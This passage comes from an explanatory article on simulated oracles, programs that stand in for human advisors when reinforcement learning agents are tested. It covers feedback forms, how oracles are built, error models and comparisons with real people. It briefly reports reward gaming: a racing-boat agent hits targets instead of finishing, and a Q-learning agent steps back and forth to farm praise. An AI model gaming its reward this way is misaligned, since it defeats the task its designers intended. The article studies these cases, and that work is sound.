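# Simulated oracles as ground truth for evaluating human-guided learning agents

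## Human-guided learning agents and why they are tested with simulated oracles

A human-guided agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error while a person helps by praising or correcting its actions, advising it on what to do next, or comparing its attempts. Researchers have trained robot arms, mobile robots and game-playing programs in this way. Testing such an agent properly requires people, who are slow, expensive and different from one another, so researchers often begin with a simulated oracle, a program with full information about the task that gives the guidance a perfect human advisor would supposedly give. They then treat the agent's results under the oracle as the ground truth, the correct standard against which they measure real advisors.

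### Learning on a small grid

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. A common teaching example is a vehicle crossing a frozen lake. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) represents the lake as a four-by-four grid of tiles. The vehicle starts on the top left tile and must reach the goal, the bottom right tile, without falling into a hole. Each tile is a state, and in each state the vehicle has four possible actions: one tile up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Everything else earns 0, including falling into a hole, which ends the attempt (an "episode").

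The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Here it is a table that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Before learning, each of the four moves has a probability of 0.25 on every tile. After successful learning, the probability of moving right should be close to zero on a tile with a hole to its right.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal version, called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s'|s, a) for the probability of landing in state s' after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

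r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ after the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal in six moves (the fewest possible) is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and reaching it in ten is worth about 0.39. Dagenais and David set γ to 1 in their experiments, and then every route that reaches the goal is worth exactly the same.

A reward like this is easy to write but hard to learn from. A vehicle that falls into a hole on its second move earns the same zero as one that gets within a tile of the goal, so the reward gives the agent no guidance until it first reaches the goal by accident. On more realistic tasks, even writing the reward is difficult. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite the case of a simulated racing boat whose agent collected the most reward by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. A person can help with both problems, by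 pointing the agent towards the goal early on or by recognising a well-run race without having a formula for one.

### What a person can tell the agent

The simplest form of guidance is evaluation, in which a person watches an action and presses one button for good and another for bad, or gives a score. Many learners turn this feedback into extra reward, R' = R + F, where R comes from the environment and F from the person. Some drop R and learn from the person alone. Because people react after the event, sometimes to one action and sometimes to several, the learner has to work out which actions the feedback was for.

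People give advice before the agent acts rather than after. Advice can concern an action ("go down from here") or a state. In Dagenais and David's set-up, advisors score tiles from −2 to +2, so "[1,1], −2" marks a hole. The software then adjusts the probability of every move onto that tile from a neighbouring one. Changing action probabilities directly, rather than through reward, is called policy shaping. An advisor has to know a nearly optimal way to do the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise one. *CueLearner* (2025) uses an intermediate form called "relative feedback", in which the person picks from a few options how the agent could have improved its action.

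To give preference feedback, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner fits a reward function that scores the preferred clips higher, then trains on it as if it were the real reward. In the user study in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), each clip lasted about two seconds and showed the agent trying to swing a pole upright. Participants could also call the two clips equal.

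The last form of guidance is takeover, in which a person takes the controls when the agent is doing badly and the agent learns from the correction. *Q-OIL* (2026) presents a takeover method for robot arms and tests it with both a model of human intervention and a few people.

Real systems mix these forms. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which people gave feedback to learning robots. The feedback included preferences, ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and people gave it through screens, speech, cameras and, in one case, a brain–computer interface. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses six types of feedback, all generated from an expert model, which is a program that could already do the task.

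### What counts as an oracle

A simulated oracle's answers usually come from either an expert model or a hand-written rule with access to facts about the task, such as the map of the lake. The standard version is the perfect oracle, which Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) describe in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* as giving dense, immediate and error-free feedback. Dense means that it answers every time, and error-free means that its answers are always correct by its own rule. A modified oracle is a perfect oracle whose answers an experimenter has deliberately made wrong, late, rare or biased.

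On the frozen lake, a perfect oracle needs only a few lines of code that read the map and mark the holes as bad and the goal as good. "To form a ground truth", Dagenais and David first ran their agent with "an idealized oracle with full information of the problem space", and then with a human advisor.

The word "oracle" is ambiguous, though, because the oracle in an experiment can both supply correct answers and stand in for a person with limited patience. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) presents a method that asks for help only when learning stalls. On a simulated cube-picking task, it matched constant querying with about half the feedback, a saving the paper describes as fewer "oracle calls". *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues,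 2026) uses a cheap image-and-text model to answer most preference questions and sends the uncertain ones to an oracle, which cuts oracle queries by up to 80 per cent. The paper's stated motive is the high cost of oracle feedback. Since a program's answers cost almost nothing, the cost that both methods reduce is that of asking a person.

### Three jobs under one name

When researchers treat an oracle as ground truth, they mostly mean that it serves as an answer key, a reference level, or a stand-in for people. Success in one of these uses does not carry over to the others, so each needs its own evidence.

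A simulated oracle can serve as an answer key only if the learner's questions have right answers and the oracle's rule finds them. The position of a hole is an easy case because the map shows it. But one sample piece of advice in Dagenais and David scores a safe tile −1 because there are holes nearby, and the map doesn't settle whether the score should be −1 or 0. Such answers should be checked against something other than the rule that produced them, by testing whether agents that follow them do well at the task and whether some actions the oracle marks as wrong would have done just as well.

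Reference levels give the scores a scale. The lower level is the same learner without any guidance, and the upper level is an agent with very good guidance, so a reader can place a human-guided agent between them. Muslimani and Taylor use an upper level with no advisor, an agent that trains directly on the task's true reward. In their tests with simulated scores, their own method came close to that level with as few as 60 pieces of feedback. A reference level only has to be reproducible. Calling it a ceiling, the best that any advisor could achieve, is a much stronger claim. That claim needs a proof that no guidance could teach the learner better, or at least a search through other kinds of advisor that finds nothing better. The amount of guidance also matters. If the oracle comments on every tile and the person comments on one tile in ten, the gap between their results reflects differences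 in both the quality and the amount of advice.

The most demanding job is standing in for people. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, set out what it takes, for programs that imitate the users of AI assistants. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- ranking agreement: the simulated users put competing agents in the same order as a trusted reference ranking does;
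- fidelity to the population: taken together, the simulated users behave like real users taken together, for instance in how they react to errors and when they accept the work;
- fidelity to the individual: each simulated user keeps the goals, constraints and manner of the particular person it represents.

Zhou and colleagues want all three because success on one can hide failure on another. A correct ranking gives little information about why it is correct, and an average can look realistic even when simulated users pursue the wrong goal.

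Oracles on simpler tasks can also resemble people at one level but not at another. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained agents on ratings of recorded attempts. The simulated ratings sorted attempts into bins by the total reward each had earned, so attempts with similar totals nearly always got the same rating. The eight human participants frequently rated such attempts differently, and used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating classes. The simulated ratings were therefore poor imitations of people's answers, yet agents that learned from them performed only slightly differently from agents that learned from the human ratings. Eight people and one learning method provide limited evidence, but the result shows why it is too coarse to ask only whether an oracle is like a person.

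The list also contains a conflict, because every mistake a programmer adds to make an oracle more like a person makes it a worse answer key.

### The case for simulated users

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) give the fullest defence of testing with simulated oracles in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*. Their term "simulated user" covers both perfect and deliberately imperfect oracles.

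One reason to test with simulated oracles is that human studies take money and time. An experimenter has to find participants, pay them, sometimes train them, obtain ethics approval, and then wait while they watch an agent learn. Huang and colleagues paid 24 people $35 each for sessions of about an hour and a half, and had to exclude two for not following the instructions. Sessions in Muslimani and Taylor's study took 1 to 1.5 hours per task, even though they had chosen tasks that need few preferences to spare their participants. For a simple demonstration, Bignold and colleagues ran 36 simulated users 100 times each, which would have taken people 3,600 hours at an hour per run.

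Human participants also make experiments harder to control. People differ in teaching style, knowledge, speed and accuracy, so an apparent difference between two algorithms may be a difference between two groups of participants. Larger samples help but cost more. If the same people test both algorithms, by the second trial they have learned how the task works and how the agent behaves, or have become tired or bored, which makes the second algorithm look better or worse than it is. A simulated oracle starts every run in the same condition, and another laboratory can repeat the whole experiment.

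An experimenter can also make a simulated oracle's answers right 80 per cent of the time without changing anything else, which no human participant could do on request. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (2019), for instance, varied only two traits of a synthetic oracle. The oracle gave advice either 5 or 1 per cent of the time, and the advice was right either always or half of the time. The experimenters chose extreme values so that the effects would be easy to see.

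These arguments are not equally strong. Saving money and time explains why researchers use oracles but does not make the results correct. Removing the differences between people makes two algorithms easier to compare, but it also hides differences that a designer needs to know about before releasing the agent to the public. The strongest argument seems to be that an oracle lets researchers control a single trait, which they could not do with human participants on any budget. Such an experiment can show, for example, that a learner tolerates late answers, but measuring how late people's answers really are requires studying people.

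Bignold and colleagues call results from simulated users "indicative" and recommend the method for early development, with human trials once the agent is complete or stable. They expect a good simulated user to reproduce human failings, and they warn that building one may take so long that it is not worth the effort. They add that a simulated user has to draw its answers from an existing solution, or at least from a body of relevant information, so it can be used for tests on known problems but not on new domains. They chose Mountain Car as their test task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, partly because simple rules can express a complete solution. Their simulated user needs only one rule, which is to approve whenever the car accelerates in the direction it is already moving.

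Human guidance is most valuable for tasks whose solution nobody can write down, but those are also the tasks for which an oracle is hardest to build. Results with oracles therefore come disproportionately from tasks that did not need a human advisor. Partial knowledge is enough to build a partial oracle, as Bignold and colleagues point out, but some tests then become impossible.

### Where the idea came from

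Simulated advisors predate most of the learning agents they now train. In the 1990s Paul Compton and his collaborators needed a way to test expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement from rules the specialist supplies. Comparing two methods of collecting these rules requires specialists to repeat the work many times, and their time is expensive. *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation*, by Cao and Compton, gives this cost as the obstacle to evaluation, and its response includes an analysis of the kinds of error human experts make. *Evaluation of Incremental Knowledge Acquisition with Simulated Experts*, by Compton and Cao, uses simulation to evaluate Ripple Down Rules, a method in which the expert builds the system incrementally. According to Bignold and colleagues, Compton thought simulation was possibly the only way to compare expert systems reliably.

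Developers of spoken dialogue systems, which hold conversations with callers or customers, faced the same expense and began to build user models. They used these models for both training and testing, and could adjust them to represent different intended audiences. Bignold and colleagues take three standards for a simulated user from this field. Consistency means that it does nothing the intended user would not do. Completeness means that it can do everything the intended user might do. Variation means that it sometimes behaves oddly, as real users do, instead of reproducing the average. A perfect oracle, by design, does not meet the standards of completeness and variation.

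In robotics, Huang and colleagues trace the idea to *The Oz of Wizard* (Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, 2009). The title reverses the "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden experimenter controls a robot to study how people respond to it. In an "Oz of Wizard" experiment, the robot is real and the human is simulated. Steinfeld and colleagues write the system's behaviour as b = f(r, h, e), a function of the robots, the humans and the environment. A Wizard of Oz study reduces this to f(h, e), because the experimenter controls the robot, and an Oz of Wizard study reduces it to f(r, e).

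Their reasons were time, logistics and risk. Testing how reliably a robot hand grips might take thousands of handshakes with hands of every size, and some robot hands could break bones. Ethics review alone, they wrote, can take two to three times as long as a cycle of technical development. Their guidelines restrict simplified humans to two cases. The first is when the risk to participants is high or human participation is infeasible, and no precise model of human behaviour is available. The second is early iterations, but they recommend publishing those results only to show that a design deserves better models or tests with people. By these rules, much work with oracles looks doubtful. Pressing a praise button for an agent on a grid endangers nobody, and an afternoon with volunteers is usually feasible, so the remaining justifications are early iterations and designs that need thousands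 of runs.

### How common oracles are

Huang, Aronson and Short counted how many papers used feedback from simulated oracles, from people, or from both. Their sample was 13 papers on robot learning from human feedback from three leading robotics conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2022, plus five well-known older and newer papers that introduced widely used algorithms. Three of the 18 papers used only simulated feedback, five used only people, and ten used both. Oracles therefore appear in 13 of the 18 papers (72 per cent), usually alongside people.

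The balance may be worse outside robotics conferences. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, and found that only 22 had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. Only 41 per cent of those 22 included any non-experts. Studies that do involve people often have few participants. Ten of the 20 robot studies reviewed by Coroiu and colleagues had fewer than 25, and the larger studies did not recruit from the groups that the robots were for. Their review included only studies with real participants, so it cannot show how many researchers tested only in simulation.

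In 11 of the 18 papers that Huang and colleagues read, the researchers acknowledged that people behave differently from oracles, usually by mentioning one or two differences, such as mistakes, missing answers or slow reactions. Most of them still used a single perfect oracle. One paper used both a perfect oracle and an imperfect one, with an error rate of 32.7 per cent, to represent a non-expert advisor.

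## How an oracle is built: what it knows, how it answers, when and in what form

The designer of an oracle chooses where its knowledge comes from, which rule turns that knowledge into answers, when it answers, and what form the answers take. Even if the oracle knows the task fully, the last three choices remain open, so two perfect oracles for the same task can give opposite feedback on the same action, each correct by its own rule.

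### Where the knowledge comes from

Hand-written rules, like those of the frozen-lake oracle, are the easiest source of knowledge to set up. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used the same simple Mountain Car rule as in their work on simulated users, but found good rules much harder to write for a simulated self-driving car. The car earns a reward equal to its speed at every step and loses 100 for each collision, so the best driving is fast and may pass close to obstacles. The oracle's rules cover only steering, advising a left turn if there is an obstacle on the right and a right turn if there is one on the left. The oracle always follows these rules, but some of its advice can still be wrong by the task's reward, and the agent has to learn to ignore that advice.

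When nobody can write the rules, researchers often train an expert program and use it as the oracle. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a driving program for 20 million steps and used it in place of a human expert. The program reached its destination in about 80 per cent of attempts and crashed in about 10 per cent. Such an oracle is perfect only in that it always answers and its answers always match its own policy.

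With a value function, an oracle can score every action in a state, whereas a policy gives it only a preferred one. Q\*(s, a) usually denotes the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V\*(s) denotes the highest of these values in state s. Experimenters can compute Q\* exactly only for small problems, so for larger ones they train an approximation, as *Q-OIL* does for simulated robot arms.

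An oracle that compares clips needs only the task's true reward, which it adds up over each clip. It doesn't need to know how to do the task. But the sum covers only what happens during the clip, so the oracle can't tell a promising position from a hopeless one unless the reward already reflects the difference.

*CueLearner* builds its oracle differently for each of its two tasks. For a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal without collisions, the oracle is a path planner. It uses a probabilistic roadmap, a method that scatters points over the free space, links those with a clear path between them, and searches the network for a route. For a simplified game of billiards, in which the agent chooses the direction of each shot, the oracle draws on an agent that the experimenters trained beforehand with double deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that the learner also uses. The billiards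 learner has a discount factor of 0, so it values a shot only by the chance of pocketing a ball at once. An oracle with the same setting would approve a shot that pockets one ball but ruins the next shot, although the aim of the game is to clear the table in as few shots as possible.

### From knowledge to an answer

The simplest rule for an oracle that approves or disapproves is to compare the agent's action with its own choice, π₀(s):

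F(s, a) = +1 if a = π₀(s), and −1 otherwise.

This treats all other actions as equally wrong, including any that are just as good. A more tolerant rule approves every action whose value is within a margin m of the best:

F(s, a) = +1 if Q\*(s, a) ≥ V\*(s) − m, and −1 otherwise.

*CueLearner* also has a margin, but measures it in degrees. When its oracles give plain approval, they approve any billiards shot within 5° of the correct direction and any robot movement within 20°. The experimenters chose these widths because they gave the best performance. A margin in degrees can exclude shots that a margin in value would include, because a shot at a different ball may be just as likely to succeed and still be 90° away from the oracle's choice.

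For preferences, the standard rule compares total rewards. Given two clips σ¹ and σ², the oracle prefers σ¹ if

Σₜ r(s¹ₜ, a¹ₜ) > Σₜ r(s²ₜ, a²ₜ),

where r is the true reward, which the learner never sees. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such a "synthetic oracle" alongside human contractors to train simulated robots and Atari players, and later work took over the construction. In Atari games with rare rewards, two clips often both earned nothing, and the oracle then answered that they were equally good.

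How an oracle handles ties affects learning. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learners, defines a "perfect" oracle that prefers the first clip if it earned more reward and the second otherwise. Read literally, this rule gives every tie to the second clip. The benchmark's software can also apply two thresholds. One makes the oracle call two clips equal if their rewards are close, and the other makes it skip a pair if neither clip earned enough. On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, either threshold made the oracle more useful than the "perfect" one. Neither threshold makes the oracle prefer the worse clip, so the improvement came from a better rule for answering with the same knowledge.

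### The same tile under different rules

A small example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the frozen lake is a three-by-three grid of tiles, with the goal in the bottom right corner and a hole in the middle of the left column. The vehicle is on the centre tile. As before, reaching the goal earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Moving right or down leaves the vehicle one move from the goal. Either choice makes a two-move trip, worth 0.9. Moving up leads to a four-move trip, worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving left ends in the hole and is worth 0. All the oracles below have this information, and the first one arbitrarily chooses right over down.

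| Rule | Right | Down | Up | Left (hole) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only the oracle's own choice | + | − | − | − |
| Approve if the value is within 0.05 of the best | + | + | − | − |
| Approve if the value is within 0.2 of the best | + | + | + | − |
| Report the reward for this one move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact-match oracle gives negative feedback on a perfect move, while the oracle with the wide margin gives positive feedback on a detour. Both are consistent, and the better teacher depends on whether the experimenter wants the vehicle to take the shortest route or only to reach its destination.

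A preference oracle that sums rewards can also fail to rank clips correctly, even when it has the exact reward. Suppose three clips start on the centre tile. One takes the direct route to the goal, one detours through the top row, and one moves into the hole. They should rank in that order, but no clip length produces this ranking. If clips are one move long, all three earn 0 and tie. At two or three moves, the direct route earns 1, but the detour still ties with the hole. At four moves, the detour reaches the goal and ranks above the hole, but it ties with the direct route because the sum has no discount and both earn 1.

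Even on a larger task, the map may not determine a single right answer. In one *CueLearner* experiment, a robot passed obstacles on the left and on the right equally often. After about 500 pieces of feedback that always favoured one side, it used that side 96 per cent of the time. Its rate of reaching the goal hardly changed, going from 80 to 83 per cent. Two oracles with opposite preferences would each have marked about half of the original robot's detours as wrong, and the task's reward would have given no reason to prefer either oracle.

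### People judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour

All the approval rules so far depend only on the state and the action, so the same action on the same tile gets the same feedback on the first day of training and on the last. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people give feedback this way.

The experimenters asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain green cells. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise and treats). The dog could not learn, because the experimenters had scripted its behaviour. In the first two episodes, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green cells, another saw it avoid them but take a longer route than necessary, and a third saw it take the ideal route.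 In the third and last episode, all three groups saw it take that same longer route.

The first step of the last episode was identical for everyone. On average, people who had seen bad behaviour before gave it +9.8, those who had seen the same route gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the ideal route gave it −10.8. So whether people praised or punished the step depended on what they had come to expect from the dog.

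MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where π is the agent's current policy, Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following that policy, and V^π(s) is the value of following it from the start. The result is positive if the action is better than what the agent would normally do.

On the small lake, suppose the vehicle already moves well from every tile except the centre, and goes round by the right-hand column after moving up. While it still chooses at random on the centre tile, its average value there is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.73 + 0)/4, or about 0.63. Moving up is worth 0.73, so it gets about +0.10. Once the vehicle has learned always to move right, its average is 0.9, and moving up gets about −0.17. In the first version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues make the same argument with any three actions of unequal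 value. The middle one deserves praise while the agent favours the worst, and criticism once it favours the best. A fixed oracle must give the middle action the same feedback in both cases.

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. It provides good evidence that people reward improvement. But when the dog repeats its usual behaviour, the advantage is zero, so the formula predicts neutral feedback, and people who saw this gave clearly negative feedback. The formula also predicts the harshest feedback for a dog that has got worse, but people who saw that did not give significantly different feedback from people whose dog had stayed the same.

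A program can give advantage feedback if it can read the learner's action probabilities. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a human trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to do this exactly, and in practice estimates the policy by watching. This oracle imitates the human habit of adjusting feedback to the learner's current policy, but it does so with information that people lack. It can also give two learners different feedback for the same action, which makes it awkward to use as ground truth for comparing them.

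The oracle's rule can determine which algorithm looks best. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each combination of three learners and three simulated trainers 99 times on an 8-by-5 grid with a row of cells to avoid. The learners were Q-learning, which treats feedback as reward and maximizes it over the long term; TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction; and their own COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage.

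- When the trainer gave only the task's reward (+5 at the goal, −1 in a bad cell), Q-learning did well and TAMER could fail. COACH did badly too, unless the experimenters let feedback reach back to earlier actions.
- When the trainer also gave +1 for every action that matched an optimal policy, TAMER did best, slightly ahead of COACH, and Q-learning did badly.
- When the trainer gave the advantage, COACH did best. TAMER failed to improve in 29 per cent of runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 episodes in 14 per cent.

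A short calculation shows why Q-learning failed with the second trainer. An agent that repeatedly steps forward and back collects +1 on every other move. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth about 50, ten times the reward for reaching the goal. The trainer's answers were all correct as comments on single actions, but Q-learning added them up as rewards. An experiment that tests several learners with one oracle therefore partly measures how well each learner's assumptions fit the oracle's rule.

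### When the oracle answers

An oracle gives the most advice when it comments on every step. Bignold and colleagues compared such an oracle with one that never repeats its advice, designed for learners that store advice and reuse it. Both oracles recommended actions in Mountain Car and were always correct. The learner without a memory used 54,083 pieces of advice on average and the learner with one used 253, but both solved the task in the same time. Counting an oracle's answers can therefore greatly overstate how much advice a learner needs if most of the answers are repetitions.

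In the same work, the oracle that gives general rules answers only if it has a rule for the current state and disagrees with the action the agent is about to take. The agent can therefore treat silence as a signal to carry on as planned. Peng and colleagues use silence more directly, by treating any action that the expert does not interrupt as acceptable. If the expert is a program that checks every action, an uninterrupted action is acceptable by the program's own rule, but a person may have failed to interrupt because they looked away.

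Preference oracles usually answer only when asked, until a budget runs out. Christiano and colleagues gave their simulated-robot learners 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic answers and compared them with learners that had 700 human ones. The budget did not control for speed, since the oracle replied immediately and the contractors took three to five seconds for an average question. Lee and colleagues vary the maximum number of questions and report the agent's score as a fraction of what the same kind of agent achieves with the true reward. The true reward is therefore used both to produce the oracle's answers and to evaluate the agent.

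An oracle can also give all its feedback before the agent starts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* prepared each set of feedback this way, typically on 10,000 clips of 50 steps each. At the contractors' speed, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to judge 10,000 pairs. Feedback prepared in advance cannot address mistakes the agent makes later, and responding to those is much of a human supervisor's job.

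### The form of the answer

In the same experiments, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues derived all six forms of feedback from expert models and the true reward:

- ratings, which sort clips into ten bins of equal width by discounted reward;
- comparisons, which leave out pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation;
- demonstrations, which show the best expert's behaviour;
- corrections, which start the expert where the agent's clip started and count only if the expert earns more;
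- descriptions, which group similar combinations of state and action and give the average reward of each group;
- descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups.

Agents generally learned best from the two descriptive forms, though demonstrations worked best on a task with a swimming robot. The descriptive oracle's advantage may come partly from how it was built, because it passes on an average of the true reward almost directly. A person would struggle to put a number on a cluster of joint angles and motor commands. The experiment is good evidence of how much an agent can learn from each form under ideal conditions, but it does little to show which form to ask people for.

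*CueLearner* makes a comparison that is closer to what people could supply. Its relative feedback is the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its value fastest:

h = ∇ₐQ(s, a) / ‖∇ₐQ(s, a)‖, or 0 if the action is already optimal.

For a moving robot, relative feedback means answering "more to the left", "more to the right" or "fine as it is". Plain approval from the same oracles took five times as many answers to give the same benefit in billiards, and almost ten times as many in navigation. Demonstrations required the fewest answers in navigation, 50 to 100 compared with 350 to 500 for relative feedback. In billiards, relative feedback did as well as demonstrations or slightly better, even though the paper calls demonstrations an upper bound because each one contains more information.

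Takeover combines timing and form, because the oracle has to decide both when to step in and what to do next. Peng and colleagues use the expert's own policy for both. Their oracle takes control if

π₀(a | s) < 0.05,

that is, if the expert would have been very unlikely to choose the agent's action. On the small lake, an expert that nearly always moves right would interrupt a vehicle moving down, for the same reason that the exact-match oracle disapproves of it.

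Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use predicted consequences instead to decide when the oracle takes over. Their software predicts the next ten steps of the agent's path, about one second of driving. The oracle takes over if the car is predicted to crash, leave the road or drive too slowly. For robot arms, it takes over if the predicted reward falls below a threshold. The *Q-OIL* oracle usually takes over when the agent's progress over the last k steps, V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ), is too small.

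### Checking the construction with people

Cai and colleagues also ran their driving task with human experts, who saw the predicted path on a screen. After 10,000 training steps, agents trained with people succeeded in 76 per cent of test drives and agents trained with the oracle in 81 per cent, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The effort differed more, with people in control for 29 per cent of the training steps and the oracle for 18 per cent. In this case, the oracle gave a fair estimate of how well the agent would drive but underestimated the human work by more than a third. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an expert who always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

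*CueLearner* ends with a test using human feedback, in which the researchers themselves gave 500 answers in under 40 minutes. They used this feedback to train a navigation policy in simulation, then ran it on a real four-legged robot, which got through several obstacle courses with few collisions. This shows that a person can supply enough feedback in a reasonable time. It is weaker evidence that the planner was a good substitute for a person, because the people giving feedback had designed the method, and the paper doesn't compare the robot's performance with that of a robot trained with the planner's feedback.

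## Oracles with built-in errors, silence and delay

A modified oracle computes the correct answer, then reverses, withholds or delays it according to a random draw or a fixed rule. These faults may differ from people's in size or pattern.

### Feedback that is right with probability C

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses two probabilities to describe an advisor who labels some of the learner's actions "right" or "wrong". L, or availability, is the probability that the advisor labels an action, and C, or accuracy, is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. The model assumes that the advisor knows the right answer and that errors occur only in conveying it to the learner, as when someone presses the wrong button.

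To use the labels, the learner estimates how likely it is that an action is good. Suppose the action has received r approvals and w disapprovals. If it is good, each approval had a probability of C and each disapproval a probability of 1 − C, so this record of labels had a probability of Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If the action is bad, the probabilities swap, which gives (1 − C)ʳCʷ. When neither case is more likely beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the action is good at

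Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ / (Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ + (1 − C)ʳCʷ).

Dividing everything by Cʷ(1 − C)ʷ leaves only the difference between approvals and disapprovals, d = r − w:

P(good) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ).

With C = 0.7, a single approval gives 0.7. Three approvals and no disapprovals give 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93, and so do 13 approvals and 10 disapprovals. At C = 0.5 the result is always 0.5, because the labels contain no information. When C is below 0.5, approval is evidence against an action, so an advisor who is right 20 per cent of the time is as useful as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, provided the learner knows C.

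The full method also assumes that each state has only one best action, so praise for one action lowers the estimates for the others. The learner multiplies the estimates for all actions by the action probabilities it derived from the task's reward, which makes this a form of policy shaping.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid with one ghost and Frogger on a 4-by-4 grid with two cars. They built the oracle by hand, marking the best action in every state. Where several actions were equally good, they changed the task to suit the oracle by taking 10 points off the reward for all but one of them.

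Learners were scored from 0, for an unadvised agent, to 1, for the highest possible reward. With a perfect oracle, the paper's own learner scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. When the oracle commented half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, the scores fell to 0.13 and 0.22. When it always commented but was right only 55 per cent of the time, the learner did about as well as an unadvised agent. Three rival methods, which first convert feedback into reward, did worse than an unadvised agent in Pac-Man under the same conditions.

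In these tests the learner knew the true value of C, which would be unknown with a new human advisor. Griffith and colleagues also tried wrong estimates of C with an oracle that was right 80 per cent of the time. An estimate of 0.55 made the learner almost ignore the advice. An estimate of 1.0 made it learn faster in both games, though they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

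### When a person repeats a mistake

The formula multiplies C by itself because it treats each label as an independent draw. This assumption fits accidental slips but not false beliefs, because someone who thinks that a safe tile on the frozen lake is a hole will criticise the move onto it every time.

Suppose an advisor forms one opinion about each action, with a 0.7 probability of being right, and then repeats it. Three approvals contain no more information than one, so the chance that the action is good is still 0.7, but the formula gives 0.93. After ten approvals, the formula gives 0.9998, although the true chance is still 0.7. With enough repetition, the learner becomes almost certain of a wrong opinion for three actions in ten.

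An oracle with C = 0.7 can't expose this weakness, because it errs at random each time and its correct answers eventually outnumber the wrong ones. Griffith and colleagues point out that enough feedback will lead the learner to the best policy as long as L is above zero and C is not exactly 0.5, but this holds for their oracle and not for the stubborn advisor. A learner that passes a test with an oracle that is wrong 30 per cent of the time could therefore still fail with a person who is wrong just as often.

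As a simple remedy, the oracle can draw an error once for each state-action pair, store it, and repeat it. Bignold and colleagues created a similar situation in their work on persistent advice, where a wrong answer stays in the learner's memory. To limit the damage, the learner follows stored advice 80 per cent of the time at first and less often with each episode.

The other number, L, makes the oracle silent at random, regardless of what the agent has just done. People are often silent for a reason, and in experiments with human teachers in Pac-Man, the usefulness of the teachers' feedback depended on how the learner interpreted silence. Some later oracles tie silence to the agent's behaviour. For example, the takeover model in *Q-OIL* does not intervene while the agent makes good progress.

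### Simulated and real advisors on Mountain Car

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* uses a simulated user that follows the single rule described earlier. It tests every combination of accuracy and availability at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, which makes 36 users. The agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the top of the hill. The user's approval adds a point and disapproval subtracts one. Each user trained 100 agents for 100 episodes.

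A small amount of mostly accurate advice greatly sped up learning, and further advice brought diminishing gains. The agent's performance dropped quickly as accuracy fell, and the loss was largest at 40 per cent accuracy. Errors did less harm when advice was more frequent.

A short calculation explains most of this. If the user comments with probability v and is right with probability c, a correct action earns on average

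v × c − v × (1 − c) = v(2c − 1)

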